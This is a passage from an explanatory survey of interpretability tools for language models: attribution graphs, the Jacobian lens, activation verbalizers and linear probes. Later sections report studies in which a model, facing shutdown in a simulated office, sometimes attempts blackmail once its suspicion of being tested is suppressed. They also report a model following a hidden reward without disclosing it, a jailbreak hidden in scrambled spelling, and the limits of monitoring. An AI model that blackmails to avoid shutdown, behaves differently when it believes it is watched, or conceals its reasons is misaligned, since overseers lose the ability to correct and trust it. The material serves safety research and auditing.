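| "say a capital" feature | 5 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| "Dallas" feature | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Error node | – | – | 1.0 |
| Total | | | 6.5 |

If the threshold is 4, the feature is active. Without the "Texas" feature the total would be 3.5, and it would switch off.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the next step is pruning. The researchers convert each contribution to a share of the target's total input, ignoring signs, and multiply the shares along each path. In the table, "Texas" supplies 46% of the input. If "Dallas" supplies 80% of the input to "Texas", the path through Texas has a strength of 0.8 × 0.46 ≈ 0.37. The direct connection from "Dallas" adds 0.08, for a total influence of 0.45. If $A$ now stands for the matrix of all these shares, the sum over paths of every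 length is

$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\dots=(I-A)^{-1}-I.$$

Removing the nodes and connections with the least influence on the output typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes often remain. A researcher reads the texts that activate each one, then uses judgment to label it and to group features that play the same role on this prompt. In the Dallas example, one of the features grouped under "Texas" responds to Texan law and government, but only its link to Texas matters there.

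### From Dallas to Austin

In the finished graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. Both routes lead to "say Austin" features, which raise the score of the word "Austin". The graph also shows a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin". This suggests that Claude 3.5 Haiku used two-step reasoning and a memorised shortcut at the same time.

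To check this, Lindsey and colleagues set one group of features at a time to a negative value in the original model. They had chosen the groups and their labels beforehand. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with words that weren't capitals.

In the most convincing test, the researchers replaced the intermediate step. They first traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching graph, with "California" features where the "Texas" ones had been. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain this, because the prompt still contained "Dallas". Similar swaps worked for places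 that aren't US states, but some required a stronger intervention.

Changes in the answer are better evidence for the graph than changes in other features. The team's method holds part of the network fixed during an intervention, so some effects on nearby features match the graph automatically.

### Rhymes, sums and refusals

The team also tested whether Haiku prepares for words it will write later. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Although the model predicts one token at a time, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the second line began. Suppressing "rabbit" there made the model write a different line that ended in "habit". The planned word also influenced earlier words in the line, such as the "like" that set up a comparison with a rabbit.

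In 25 other poems, the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the transcoder lacks features for many of the words. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) counts a state as an active part of planning only if replacing it changes the rhyme. Being able to decode the rhyme from it with a probe is not enough. The "rabbit" experiment passes this test because intervening at the line break changed the last word, while the same intervention at other positions had no effect.

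For the sum 36 + 59, Haiku uses two routes in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer and activates a feature for sums near 92. The other uses only the final digits, where a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activates one for "sum ends in 5". Together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 but kept the original tens digit. Suppressing the features for the other number's 9 gave 91, although the same logic predicts 92, so the account is incomplete. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1, but the graph doesn't show those steps.

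In one of the two kinds of refusal the team studied, Haiku declines to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which make a toxic gas when mixed, though it will advertise either one alone. Across many such prompts, features for particular dangers feed into general "harmful request" features, which lead to refusal. Transcoders trained on ordinary text without chat transcripts had very few refusal features. The researchers suggest that the model learns about separate dangers in its initial training, and that later training connects them to a general tendency to refuse.

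The other kind of refusal is admitting ignorance. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default in conversations, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model says basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologises when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, the model named apparently random sports, including chess. The mechanism can also fail without intervention. The model credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper he didn't write, and some "known answer" features were weakly active, presumably because his name was familiar. However, switching on the "unknown name" features didn't make the model refuse the question about Jordan, so those features can't be the whole mechanism.

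### How often tracing works

Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their published examples from those. Even these explanations cover only a small part of what the model was doing. A trained person could often spot the main mechanism in ten minutes and usually understood the overall process within one to two hours, not counting follow-up experiments. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, each usable explanation takes four to eight hours on average.

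Automation might reduce the labour. In 2025 the team found no automatic way of grouping features that worked for all its examples. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes an automatic method. *ADAG* (2026) groups the nodes with a clustering algorithm and uses language models to describe the groups. Its tests used questions about state capitals and harmful medical advice in Llama 3.1 8B.

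Error nodes are harder to deal with. The Haiku transcoder's reconstruction error is 21.7% on the team's normalised measure. In one graph for the 18-layer model, the team could trace only 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt, and the rest came from error nodes. With single-layer transcoders, they could trace 37%. The errors also tend to be worst on unusual inputs. When a user hid a request for malware behind scrambled spelling and capital letters, Haiku refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the team couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. This is a serious weakness when investigating jailbreaks, which often use strange text.

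Like the neuron circuits found with RelP, the original graphs don't explain why an attention head attended where it did. In one example, a prompt mentions Aunt Sally and later stops after the word "Aunt". The graph shows only that Haiku produced "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the option labelled B but doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

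The copy may also respond to changes differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. One layer after an intervention, the copy and the original changed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Agreement got much worse over many layers, so short chains in a graph are more trustworthy than long ones.

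### Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps?

Letting a transcoder write to many layers may also cause it to hide real intermediate steps. Ameisen and colleagues raised this risk themselves. In the Copenhagen example, the single-layer version showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another, but the cross-layer graph did not. In February 2026, Georg Lange and collaborators argued in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* that the training objective rewards such omissions.

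Their main evidence is a tiny network that they wired by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. The first layer checks whether the first two of four inputs differ and whether the last two differ, and the second layer checks whether both are true. A cross-layer transcoder trained on this network achieved perfect reconstruction, but its second-layer features were never active. Its first-layer features wrote the final answer directly, like a lookup table. Anyone reading the resulting graph would conclude that the network solves the problem in one step. Single-layer transcoders trained on the same network kept both steps.

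The sparsity penalty favors a single early feature that writes to several layers over separate features that each write to one, even if the real network computes something new at each layer. The penalty depends on the length of the single vector formed by joining all of a feature's output vectors end to end. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{4}=2$. Four separate features that each write a vector of length 1 to one layer have a total length of 4. With equal activations, the single early feature therefore incurs about half the penalty.

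The evidence from real language models is weaker. In GPT-2, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while single-layer transcoders had no such imbalance. The researchers also examined how Google's Gemma 2 2B continues the MIT software licence, in which "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". Single-layer transcoders had general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. The cross-layer graph had no such features, which suggested that the model had only memorised the text. Nobody knows the true mechanism, so the single-layer version could be the misleading one, but its verb features also work on new text, which is evidence for it.

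One objection to the toy example is that a single layer could have solved the problem, so the transcoder's solution was reasonable. Lange replies that the purpose is to learn how this particular network solved it, and it used two steps. The researchers' preferred fix is to penalise each output vector separately. A reader who tried something similar on Qwen 3 reported little change in how active features were spread across layers.

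This argument does little to weaken the Dallas result. A method biased towards skipping steps is unlikely to have added a false Texas step, and the swap to Sacramento confirmed that step in the original model. The argument matters more when a graph shows no intermediate steps, because the answer may look memorised when the model actually used steps that the graph left out.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) introduces a cross-layer transcoder that selects the most active features across all layers together, rather than separately in each layer. Over 100 prompts, with the same total number of active features, this raised the share of influence that avoided error nodes by 0.04. But a transcoder that skips steps can also score well on this measure if it reconstructs the outputs accurately, so a higher score doesn't show that the transcoder captures every step. Some researchers would build circuits from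 neurons instead, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that many transcoder features correspond to individual neurons.

### Replications on open models

Outsiders can't inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights, so they have repeated the work on open models. In a joint account published in August 2025 on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, several research groups reported that reimplementations of the method had reproduced many of the original findings and that free software could now trace circuits in small models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to images, using Gemma 3 4B.

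Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* is a useful check on the method because earlier researchers had already partly explained the mechanism. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small must supply a later year, and previous work had found neurons that favour years after the starting one. Goodfire used a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, which matched the model's next token 59% of the time, and found relevant features without the earlier study's laborious experiments. The results were messier than the earlier finding, with some features favouring late years whatever the starting year, one working only when the starting year was 11, and another favouring even numbers. This may be partly because Goodfire picked features using a single prompt.

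The finding that models plan rhymes has been only partly replicated. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used transcoders to study rhyming couplets in Alibaba's Qwen 3 models. In the larger models, with 8 to 14 billion weights, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the rhyme. But there was no strong evidence that the planned rhyme shaped the words leading up to it, as "rabbit" had in Haiku. Even the 14-billion-weight model rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time, so the difference from Haiku may be due to ability.

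### Attention and long answers

Anthropic addressed the missing account of attention in July 2025. Before softmax, a head's score for a pair of positions depends on the residual stream at both: $x_q W_{QK}\, x_k^\top$, where $q$ is the position that is looking and $k$ the one it looks at. If a sparse autoencoder splits each vector into features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features,

$$\sum_{i,j} f_i\,g_j\,\bigl(d_i W_{QK}\, d_j^\top\bigr),$$

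plus terms for biases and errors. Here $f_i$ and $g_j$ are the activations at the two positions, and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the features' directions. With 200 active features at each position, there are 40,000 pairs, which researchers can rank by size. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, also calculate how much each head contributes to each connection in the graph, to find out which heads are worth explaining.

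For Aunt Sally, the important heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the team removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from those heads' input at "Sally", Haiku gave generic aunt names instead. In the multiple-choice question, the heads attend to "correct answer" features, and moving these to another option changed the model's choice. Because of error nodes, the team still could not see how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

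When Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads respond if the colour and the fruit fit together, and others respond if they clash. To the team's surprise, the model doesn't seem to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question. Changing the colour these heads read from yellow to red turned the answer from "Yes" to "No". Some of the same heads also help check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

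In the extended method, Kamath and colleagues replaced transcoders with sparse autoencoders at every layer to keep track of individual heads, but this made connections through the MLP layers nonlinear. The method also explains attention scores better than attention itself, because softmax makes the attention each position receives depend on the scores of all the others. A head may attend to "Sally" partly because nothing else in the prompt scores well. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* offers another way to find what a head matches on, by splitting the space of possible matches into a few interpretable parts.

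Long outputs pose another problem, because each graph explains one token and a reasoning model may write thousands before it answers. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds one graph for each step of the written reasoning. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens and merges the results into a graph for each sentence. Both methods rely on transcoders, so transcoder errors carry over into their graphs.

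Other methods measure how parts of the text influence later parts, without using features. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) divides the reasoning into units, leaves out one at a time and measures how the probability of later units changes. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) follows influence from the prompt through each generated token to later ones. These methods can show that an answer depended on a particular sentence, but not what the network computed from it.

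### From one prompt to the whole model

A graph that has passed intervention tests is good evidence that a mechanism exists and affected one answer, but it doesn't show how often the model uses that mechanism. Haiku could use Texas as an intermediate step for Dallas and rely entirely on a memorized answer for a more famous pair of cities. Researchers would have to run traces or interventions on many such prompts to find out.

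Some mechanisms do appear in very different settings. Tracing sums alone would not have revealed that the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal's founding ends in 9, so the publication year ends in 5. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

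Other mechanisms are hard to follow from one prompt to the next, because the transcoder splits them up. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Two graphs can therefore have no features in common even when the model does much the same thing on both prompts.

The transcoder's weights don't depend on the prompt, so in principle they could give a general map, but interference weights make such a map hard to read. The team got a readable map for two-digit addition by keeping only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 possible sums. That worked because the team could list every input, which isn't possible for deception or most other things a safety researcher would want to examine.

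Graphs are weakest as evidence that something is absent. By default they show only active features, so they can miss cases where the important event is one feature keeping another inactive, as with "can't answer". A dangerous step could also be inside an error node or a pruned part of the graph. Lindsey and colleagues write that if their methods found no problem in a model, that would be only very modest evidence of its safety.

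## Turning internal states into words

An attribution graph is hard to interpret until someone has labelled its nodes, which can take hours. Two newer kinds of tool produce text directly from an activation vector. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix and lists the highest-scoring tokens. An activation verbalizer is a language model trained to describe the vector in sentences. A verbalizer can express much more than the lens, which can only list single tokens, but it is also more likely to describe things that aren't in the vector.

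### How the Jacobian lens works

The J-lens improves on an older tool called the logit lens, which takes the residual stream from a middle layer and applies the unembedding matrix as if that layer were the last. This often works in late layers but mostly yields fragments in earlier ones, because the network doesn't use the same directions for the same words at every depth.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic corrected for this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They measured how a tiny change to the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the final layer's stream at that position and at later ones. The matrix of these effects is a Jacobian, and the J-lens uses its average:

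$$J_\ell=\left\langle \frac{\partial x^{\text{last}}_{s}}{\partial x^{\ell}_{t}}\right\rangle_{s\ge t}.$$

Here $x^{\ell}_{t}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $x^{\text{last}}_{s}$ is the final layer's stream at position $s$. The angle brackets mean the average over all such pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. To read a vector $h$, the researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then apply the model's own normalisation, unembedding matrix $W_U$ and softmax:

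$$\text{lens}(h)=\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h)\bigr).$$

The logit lens is the special case where $J_\ell$ changes nothing.

The averaging matters because an activation has different effects on different prompts. On "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a state that represents a spider pushes the model towards "8". On most other prompts, the same state would make "spider" more likely. Here is an invented example with a two-dimensional stream, two words and no normalisation. The unembedding matrix takes the score for "spider" from the first coordinate and for "eight" from the second. The state is $h=(0,1)$, and each prompt's Jacobian maps it to a different final vector.

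| Method | Final vector | "spider" | "eight" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Jacobian from a prompt asking for the animal | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Jacobian from a prompt asking for its legs | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 |
| Jacobian from a story about the animal | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| J-lens (average of the three Jacobians) | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |

Softmax turns the average scores into 73% for "spider" and 27% for "eight". The logit lens produces "eight" because it decodes this layer's coordinates incorrectly, while the leg-counting prompt produces it because the model works out how many legs a spider has.

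The average also includes effects on later tokens. In a review for *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Neel Nanda explains why this helps. A model that has just read "Michael Jordan" probably retrieves "basketball" immediately, in case it is needed, although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. In the paper's tests, versions of the lens that ignore later tokens did only slightly better than the logit lens.

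Another alternative, the tuned lens, trains a map at each layer to match the model's final prediction, and it tends to skip to the answer. On a question where the model had to identify Mars to reach the answer "red", the J-lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" at successively later layers, while the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network. The J-lens is the worst of the three at predicting the next token, but it was the best at finding the intermediate concept on all six sets of prompts where that concept was known. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them.

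### Swapping concepts in the J-space

The lens assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer, given by a row of $W_U J_\ell$. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a combination of these directions can reproduce practically any vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of vectors that a few of the directions can build:

$$h_J=\sum_{i} c_i v_i,\qquad c_i\ge 0,\quad \text{at most } k \text{ of the } c_i \text{ nonzero}.$$

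They usually set $k$ to 25 or less. An activation's J-space component is the nearest such vector to it. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, this component accounts for no more than 10% of the variance in activations.

To test whether this small component matters, the researchers swapped concepts. They measured how much the stream contained of two word directions, exchanged the two amounts, and left everything at right angles to both directions unchanged. On the question about the animal that spins webs, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from "8" to "6", though neither animal appears in the prompt or the answer. On 50 two-step questions, with the replacement chosen at random from the same category, the answer changed to match the replacement 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

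Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, which is good evidence that the model works out the animal first. The "spider" direction might instead contain a trace of "8", so that swapping the animals changes the answer directly, but then both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The J-lens also showed the larger Opus 4.5 working through (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in order, with 21 at the top of the readout first, then 42 and finally 49.

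Another experiment compared the J-space with the rest of the activation. The researchers found a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied it. They then split each direction into a part inside the J-space, which carried roughly 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part gave the expected answer on 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder while holding the J-space part at its original value, that rate fell to 6%. So most of what the model represents about a concept has little influence on this kind of reasoning unless it passes through the J-space.

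### Spanish passages and line breaks

The next experiment shows that a word can appear in the readout without affecting the current task. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" throughout the accompanying question. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish, and it still detected when the researchers had inserted a French sentence into the text. "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in all these tasks, and results were similar across eight passages.

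The lens can also miss information that the model is using. To continue a text with lines of a fixed width, a model has to keep track of how many characters it has used. While Sonnet 4.5 did this, the lens showed almost no numbers. When the model was asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same swap had no effect on where the model broke its lines.

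In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position over a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. The model still wrote fluent text, and its scores barely changed on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage. Accuracy on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

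Besides reasoning, the damage extended to translation, summarising and sonnet writing, which all fell well below the level of an unmodified Haiku 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model needs the J-space to pass a concept to whatever process the context calls for, and can do without it for routine work. But they have no way to predict which tasks will need it.

The paper compares this to the "global workspace" theory of the brain, in which only a small part of what the brain processes is available for speech and deliberate thought. For transparency, the comparison is mostly a reason for caution. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, note in their commentary that people often give fictitious accounts of how they reached a decision. They suspect a similar gap between what language models do and what they report, and cite Claude's mistaken account of how it does addition.

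### Suppressing the suspicion of a test

The most worrying result comes from a simulated office where Sonnet 4.5 reads the company's email and learns that an executive plans to shut the model down that day and is having an affair. In 180 runs the model never attempted blackmail, but in 71% of them it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. The readouts included words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the prompt.

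Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments. Mentions of a test fell to 3% of runs, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%). In most of the other runs it still refused on principle, so suspecting a test was only one of its reasons for behaving well.

Nanda is wary of this result. The intervention may simply stop the model from writing words like "test", and the absence of those words from its own text may change how it acts. That would be a real change in behaviour, but it wouldn't show that a silent belief had been restraining the model. Nanda still expects some genuine effect, because the original model never attempted blackmail even when it didn't mention a test. About 52 of the original runs had no such mention, and at a rate of 7%, three or four of them would be expected to end in blackmail. This is modest support for a genuine effect,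 since a gap of three or four cases is small and those runs may have differed in other ways.

### Nanda's replication on Qwen

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using only 25 prompts. Nanda says they replicated the core claims, but the results were uneven. The experiments on multilingual prompts and misspelled words worked. Telling the model to keep a concept in mind had moderate success. Swapping concepts shifted the model's reports in the expected direction, but only weakly. The layers divided into stages less cleanly than Claude's. The experiments on rhymes and arithmetic failed, perhaps because the team made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model.

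The most important discrepancy is in the results on two-step questions. Swapping the intermediate concept had some effect on Qwen, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda thinks the questions were too easy. If a model stores France and Paris in related directions, replacing "France" also partly replaces "Paris", so the experiment can't show whether there was a second step. Anthropic's timing result is evidence against this explanation for Claude. For Qwen, it is still unclear whether the concepts the lens finds are steps in the model's reasoning.

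Nanda nevertheless finds the case for a "working memory" of intermediate concepts compelling, mainly because of the experiments on Claude. The J-lens gives a rough approximation of this working memory, and Nanda expects it to miss important things and produce false positives. Nanda would use it early in an investigation to generate hypotheses, then test them by other means.

Qwen's vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases as single tokens, and the team found that phrases meaning "what does it mean" appeared near the top of the readout on ambiguous sentences. After a line that might have been verse, such a phrase appeared first, followed by "song" or "poem". Steering against these phrases made Qwen less likely to recognise puns and wordplay. The evidence is preliminary, since the team picked the prompts by hand and removing the directions had little effect. But the team suspects that models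 with mostly English vocabularies have similar states, which the lens can't show because their vocabularies have no single token for them.

### What the lens leaves out

The J-lens is seriously limited because it can only produce single tokens. On a question whose hidden step is photosynthesis, its closest output was "phot", and in the office scenario it gave "black" for blackmail. Gurnee and colleagues tried a "template lens" that gives a direction to each of about 12,700 common words, based on the model's average activation just before the word would appear. Replacing the Tchaikovsky direction with the Beethoven one changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. However, like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes shows the final answer instead of the intermediate step.

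A list of words also has no grammar, so an investigator who sees "user", "assistant" and "lying" in a readout can't tell who is lying to whom. A word may appear because the prompt mentioned it, not because the model came up with it. In tests where Claude copied an unrelated sentence, a concept mentioned in the prompt appeared in the readout on most trials, almost as often as when Claude was told to concentrate on it. Telling Claude not to think about the concept made little difference.

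The researchers don't know whether the readouts from the first third of the network are noisy because the lens fails there or because those layers contain nothing to read. One experiment suggests that the model itself changes at about that depth. They replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of two countries' input vectors and tracked the activations without using the lens. In early layers, the activation varied smoothly with the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, it settled sharply on one country or the other. This doesn't rule out readable content in earlier layers.

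The model can do a lot outside the J-space, and this is the hardest limit to fix. If training reinforced a kind of misbehaviour until it was as routine as breaking lines, the misbehaviour might never show up in the J-space. Training also changes the J-space itself, sometimes by design. The researchers therefore don't claim that monitoring the J-space is enough to catch a dangerous plan.

### Activation oracles

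Activation verbalizers avoid the single-token limit by having a language model write the description. One kind, the activation oracle, answers a researcher's questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" Karvonen and colleagues introduced the name in December 2025.

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. Researchers can get these by giving a model an instruction, such as to keep bringing up quantum mechanics, and recording its activations in the conversation that follows. Because they know what the model was trying to do, they can write a question about it and train the oracle to produce the correct answer. Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles answered better if they were first trained on a more general task of turning activations into text.

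This training signal covers only properties that researchers already know how to set up. For other properties, the oracle has to generalise, and it may guess a plausible answer from the question without reading the activation. For example, it might answer "yes" when asked whether the model thought the user was Russian, simply because the question mentions it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports two problems with several oracles trained for Claude Opus 4.6. Simply rewording a question raised or lowered scores by about 10%. When asked about a response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently produced an unrelated theory about memorable brand names. The researchers used a single narrow set of questions, which probably made both problems worse, so better oracles may exist.

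### Rebuilding the activation from the description

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no questions or answers. It consists of two language models, a verbalizer $V$ that turns an activation into text and a reconstructor $R$ that turns the text back into an activation. Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related method. For each activation $h$, training works as follows:

1. The verbalizer, which starts as a copy of the model under study, receives $h$ in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens.
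2. The reconstructor, which starts as a copy of the same model's layers up to the one that $h$ came from, reads only $z$ and produces an estimate of $h$.
3. Ordinary training makes the reconstructor more accurate, and reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate estimates.

Both models therefore work to reduce the same error,

$$\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim V(h)}\,\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2.$$

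Reconstruction is a stronger check than question answering because the reconstructor never sees the activation. Anything specific to this activation that it recovers must have come through the text, and it can recover very little from a vague description that would suit any conversation. The check also works on every activation, including those nobody would think to ask about. But it scores the description as a whole, not each statement. Given a passage about a Korean dynasty, the verbalizer might name a king whom the passage never mentions, and the reconstructor could still produce a vector close to the right one because the king's name identifies the right country and period.

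Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built NLAs for three Claude models. The NLAs' descriptions let the reconstructors recover 60–80% of the variance in the activations, far more than the J-space accounts for. The descriptions also became more informative during training, as measured by five tests where the researchers knew what an activation should contain. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% in one score for Opus 4.6. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests are better for comparing NLAs with one another than for showing that NLAs reveal something new.

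The plausibility of the descriptions is weak evidence that they reflect the activations, because of how training begins. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense when it receives an activation, so the researchers start by training it on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which read passages of text and described what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. Opus never saw the activations, so the verbalizer first learns to write what an outsider would guess. At that stage, reconstruction already recovers 30–40% of the variance. Improvement beyond that level shows that the descriptions have become more informative about the activations.

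### Catching invented descriptions

One worry is that the two models will develop a private code, so that the text means one thing to a person and another to the reconstructor. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words. But early runs that skipped the training on summaries sometimes degenerated into garbled text even as reconstruction improved, and the researchers think enough further training could produce a code.

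Plain false statements are a more immediate problem. NLAs make false claims about the original text at a substantial rate, and more training doesn't reduce it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some ways to tell which claims to trust:

- Claims about the theme of a passage are right more often than claims about names or quotations.
- Claims that recur in the descriptions of several nearby tokens are more likely to be true.
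- Deleting a true claim usually harms reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though the difference is too noisy to settle any single case.

The descriptions also agree well with the features that sparse autoencoders find, but the agreement is hard to measure because the descriptions tend to be more specific than feature labels.

Researchers can also edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Given the first line of the couplet about the carrot, Opus 4.6 normally ends the second with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. About half the time this changed the rhyme as intended, usually to "mouse" or "house", but some of the lines were odd.

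That edit might work just by promoting the word "mouse", but a second experiment is harder to dismiss. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random vector. This suggests the description captured something about why the model chose even numbers. The behaviour was fragile, though, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

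Statements about what a model is privately considering are the most useful to an auditor and the hardest to check, because nobody can look up whether, for example, Claude suspected a test. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* avoids calling even absurd-seeming descriptions false, since a model reading a recipe could conceivably be representing dogs. The best available check is to change the situation and see whether the descriptions change in the expected direction. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to seem more realistic, signs of suspicion in the descriptions fell or stayed the same on every one, though several of the differences were within the noise. This supports comparing descriptions between conditions, which is how Anthropic can use verbalizers in audits before release, but it doesn't show how strongly a model suspects a test.

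Verbalizers also miss things. On the blackmail evaluation, the NLA detected suspicion less often than Opus 4.6 wrote that it was being tested. The NLA described only 50 tokens from each response, since describing every token of a long transcript is too slow. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the model's written suspicion didn't mention it.

A verbalizer may also add information that wasn't in the activation, because it is a capable language model. Given an activation that represents only a spider, it might infer "eight legs", and a reader couldn't tell that this detail came from the verbalizer. The J-lens is less exposed to this problem because it is a fixed linear map. Nanda takes some reassurance when the two methods agree, but notes that both rely on the way the model represents words, so they could share blind spots. Some information may be impossible for the model to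 put into words. For example, a model with an implanted backdoor may be unable to describe the trigger, even when other methods can find it in the activations.

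## Checking a model for known and hidden problems

If a developer can name a problem and collect examples of it, a linear probe may be enough to detect it, without anyone describing the model's internal states in words. For instance, to catch people using a chatbot to plan cyberattacks, the developer can collect attack requests and harmless requests and train a probe to tell their activations apart. Problems that nobody has noticed are much harder to check for because there are no examples to train on. Researchers test methods for finding such problems by planting flaws in models, and Anthropic now uses some of these methods on its own models before release.

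### How a linear probe works

Suppose a prompt has $n$ tokens, and let $x_j$ be the residual stream at token $j$ in one chosen layer. A simple probe consists of a vector of weights $w$ and an offset $b$. It scores every token, averages the scores and converts the result into a probability:

$$p=\sigma\Bigl(b+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w\cdot x_j\Bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $p$ is the estimated probability that the prompt is harmful. Training leaves the language model alone and adjusts only $w$ and $b$, to make this loss as small as possible over the labelled examples:

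$$-\sum_i \bigl[\ell_i \log p_i+(1-\ell_i)\log(1-p_i)\bigr].$$

The label $\ell_i$ is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. If the average score is 2 and the offset is −1, then $p=\sigma(1)\approx 0.73$. The loss for this prompt is 0.31 if it is harmful and 1.31 if it is harmless, so training makes a larger correction when a harmless prompt is mistaken for a harmful one. After training, the developer picks a threshold for $p$ above which the system takes an action, such as blocking the answer.

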